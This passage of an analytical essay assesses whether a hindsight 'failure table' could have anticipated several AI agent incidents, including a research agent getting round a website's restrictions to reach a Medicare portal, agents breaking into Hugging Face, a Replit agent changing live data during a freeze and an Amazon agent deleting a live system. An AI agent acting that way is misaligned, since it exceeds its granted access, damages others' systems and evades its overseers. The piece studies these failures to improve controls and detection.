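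Ministers described the impact as relatively minor, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Once the news was public, the government quickly set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. OpenAI apologised and announced its own Australian taskforce, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). By 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised to members of parliament and outlined new internal controls, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

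### Would a failure table have helped?

A competent analyst could plausibly have written a row for each of these incidents beforehand. However, the rows and diagnoses below are judgements made in hindsight, which makes failures look more foreseeable than they were. They are not findings by the companies or investigators.

| Incident | A row the table could have held | What mainly failed |
|---|---|---|
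| Replit | Agent changes live data during a freeze | Authority: the agent had access it didn't need |
| Meta researcher's email | Agent loses an instruction during a long session | Authority: the owner had no working remote stop |
| Amazon | Agent deletes a live system using its operator's permissions | Authority: nobody else had to approve the change |
| Claude's answers | Answers get worse without an error | Detection |
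| Anthropic's tests | Test environment can reach the internet | Detection: neither company confirmed the isolation |
| Medicare | Research agent gets round a website's restrictions | Detection, then notification |

The Replit row is the easiest to defend because Microsoft's list of agent failures, published three months earlier, already included an agent that deletes a whole database table after a vague request. The row for Claude's answers is the weakest. It is so broad that it would fit almost any fault in a language model, and it wouldn't have led anyone to check which servers were handling short requests.

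All six incidents have a row in the table, which is a little suspicious given that 12 of the first 15 failures in Wu's assistant concerned something no check had ever covered. This may be partly because newspapers prefer failures they can describe in a sentence, which are also the ones an analyst is likely to think of. Hindsight probably explains the rest.

Writing the row wouldn't have been enough, because an analyst would have given it a good detection score. Anthropic already knew that answers could get worse, and it had benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. To find out that the score was wrong, someone would have had to misdirect 0.8 per cent of test requests on purpose and check whether any of the evaluations detected it.

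Assigning an owner to the security tests' row would have mattered more than scoring it. Each of the two companies involved could reasonably have assumed that the other had confirmed the isolation. If one named person had been responsible for trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before every run, and for cancelling the run if the attempt succeeded, the open connection would have been a loud failure before any model started work.

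In the Medicare incident, the useful entry would have been a deadline for telling the affected organisation, along with a contact's name and phone number. A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident could have shortened the 29 days after OpenAI found the access, but not the 54 days before. That earlier delay depended on how often someone at OpenAI read the traces, and the review that found the access began only after a different group of agents had broken into Hugging Face.
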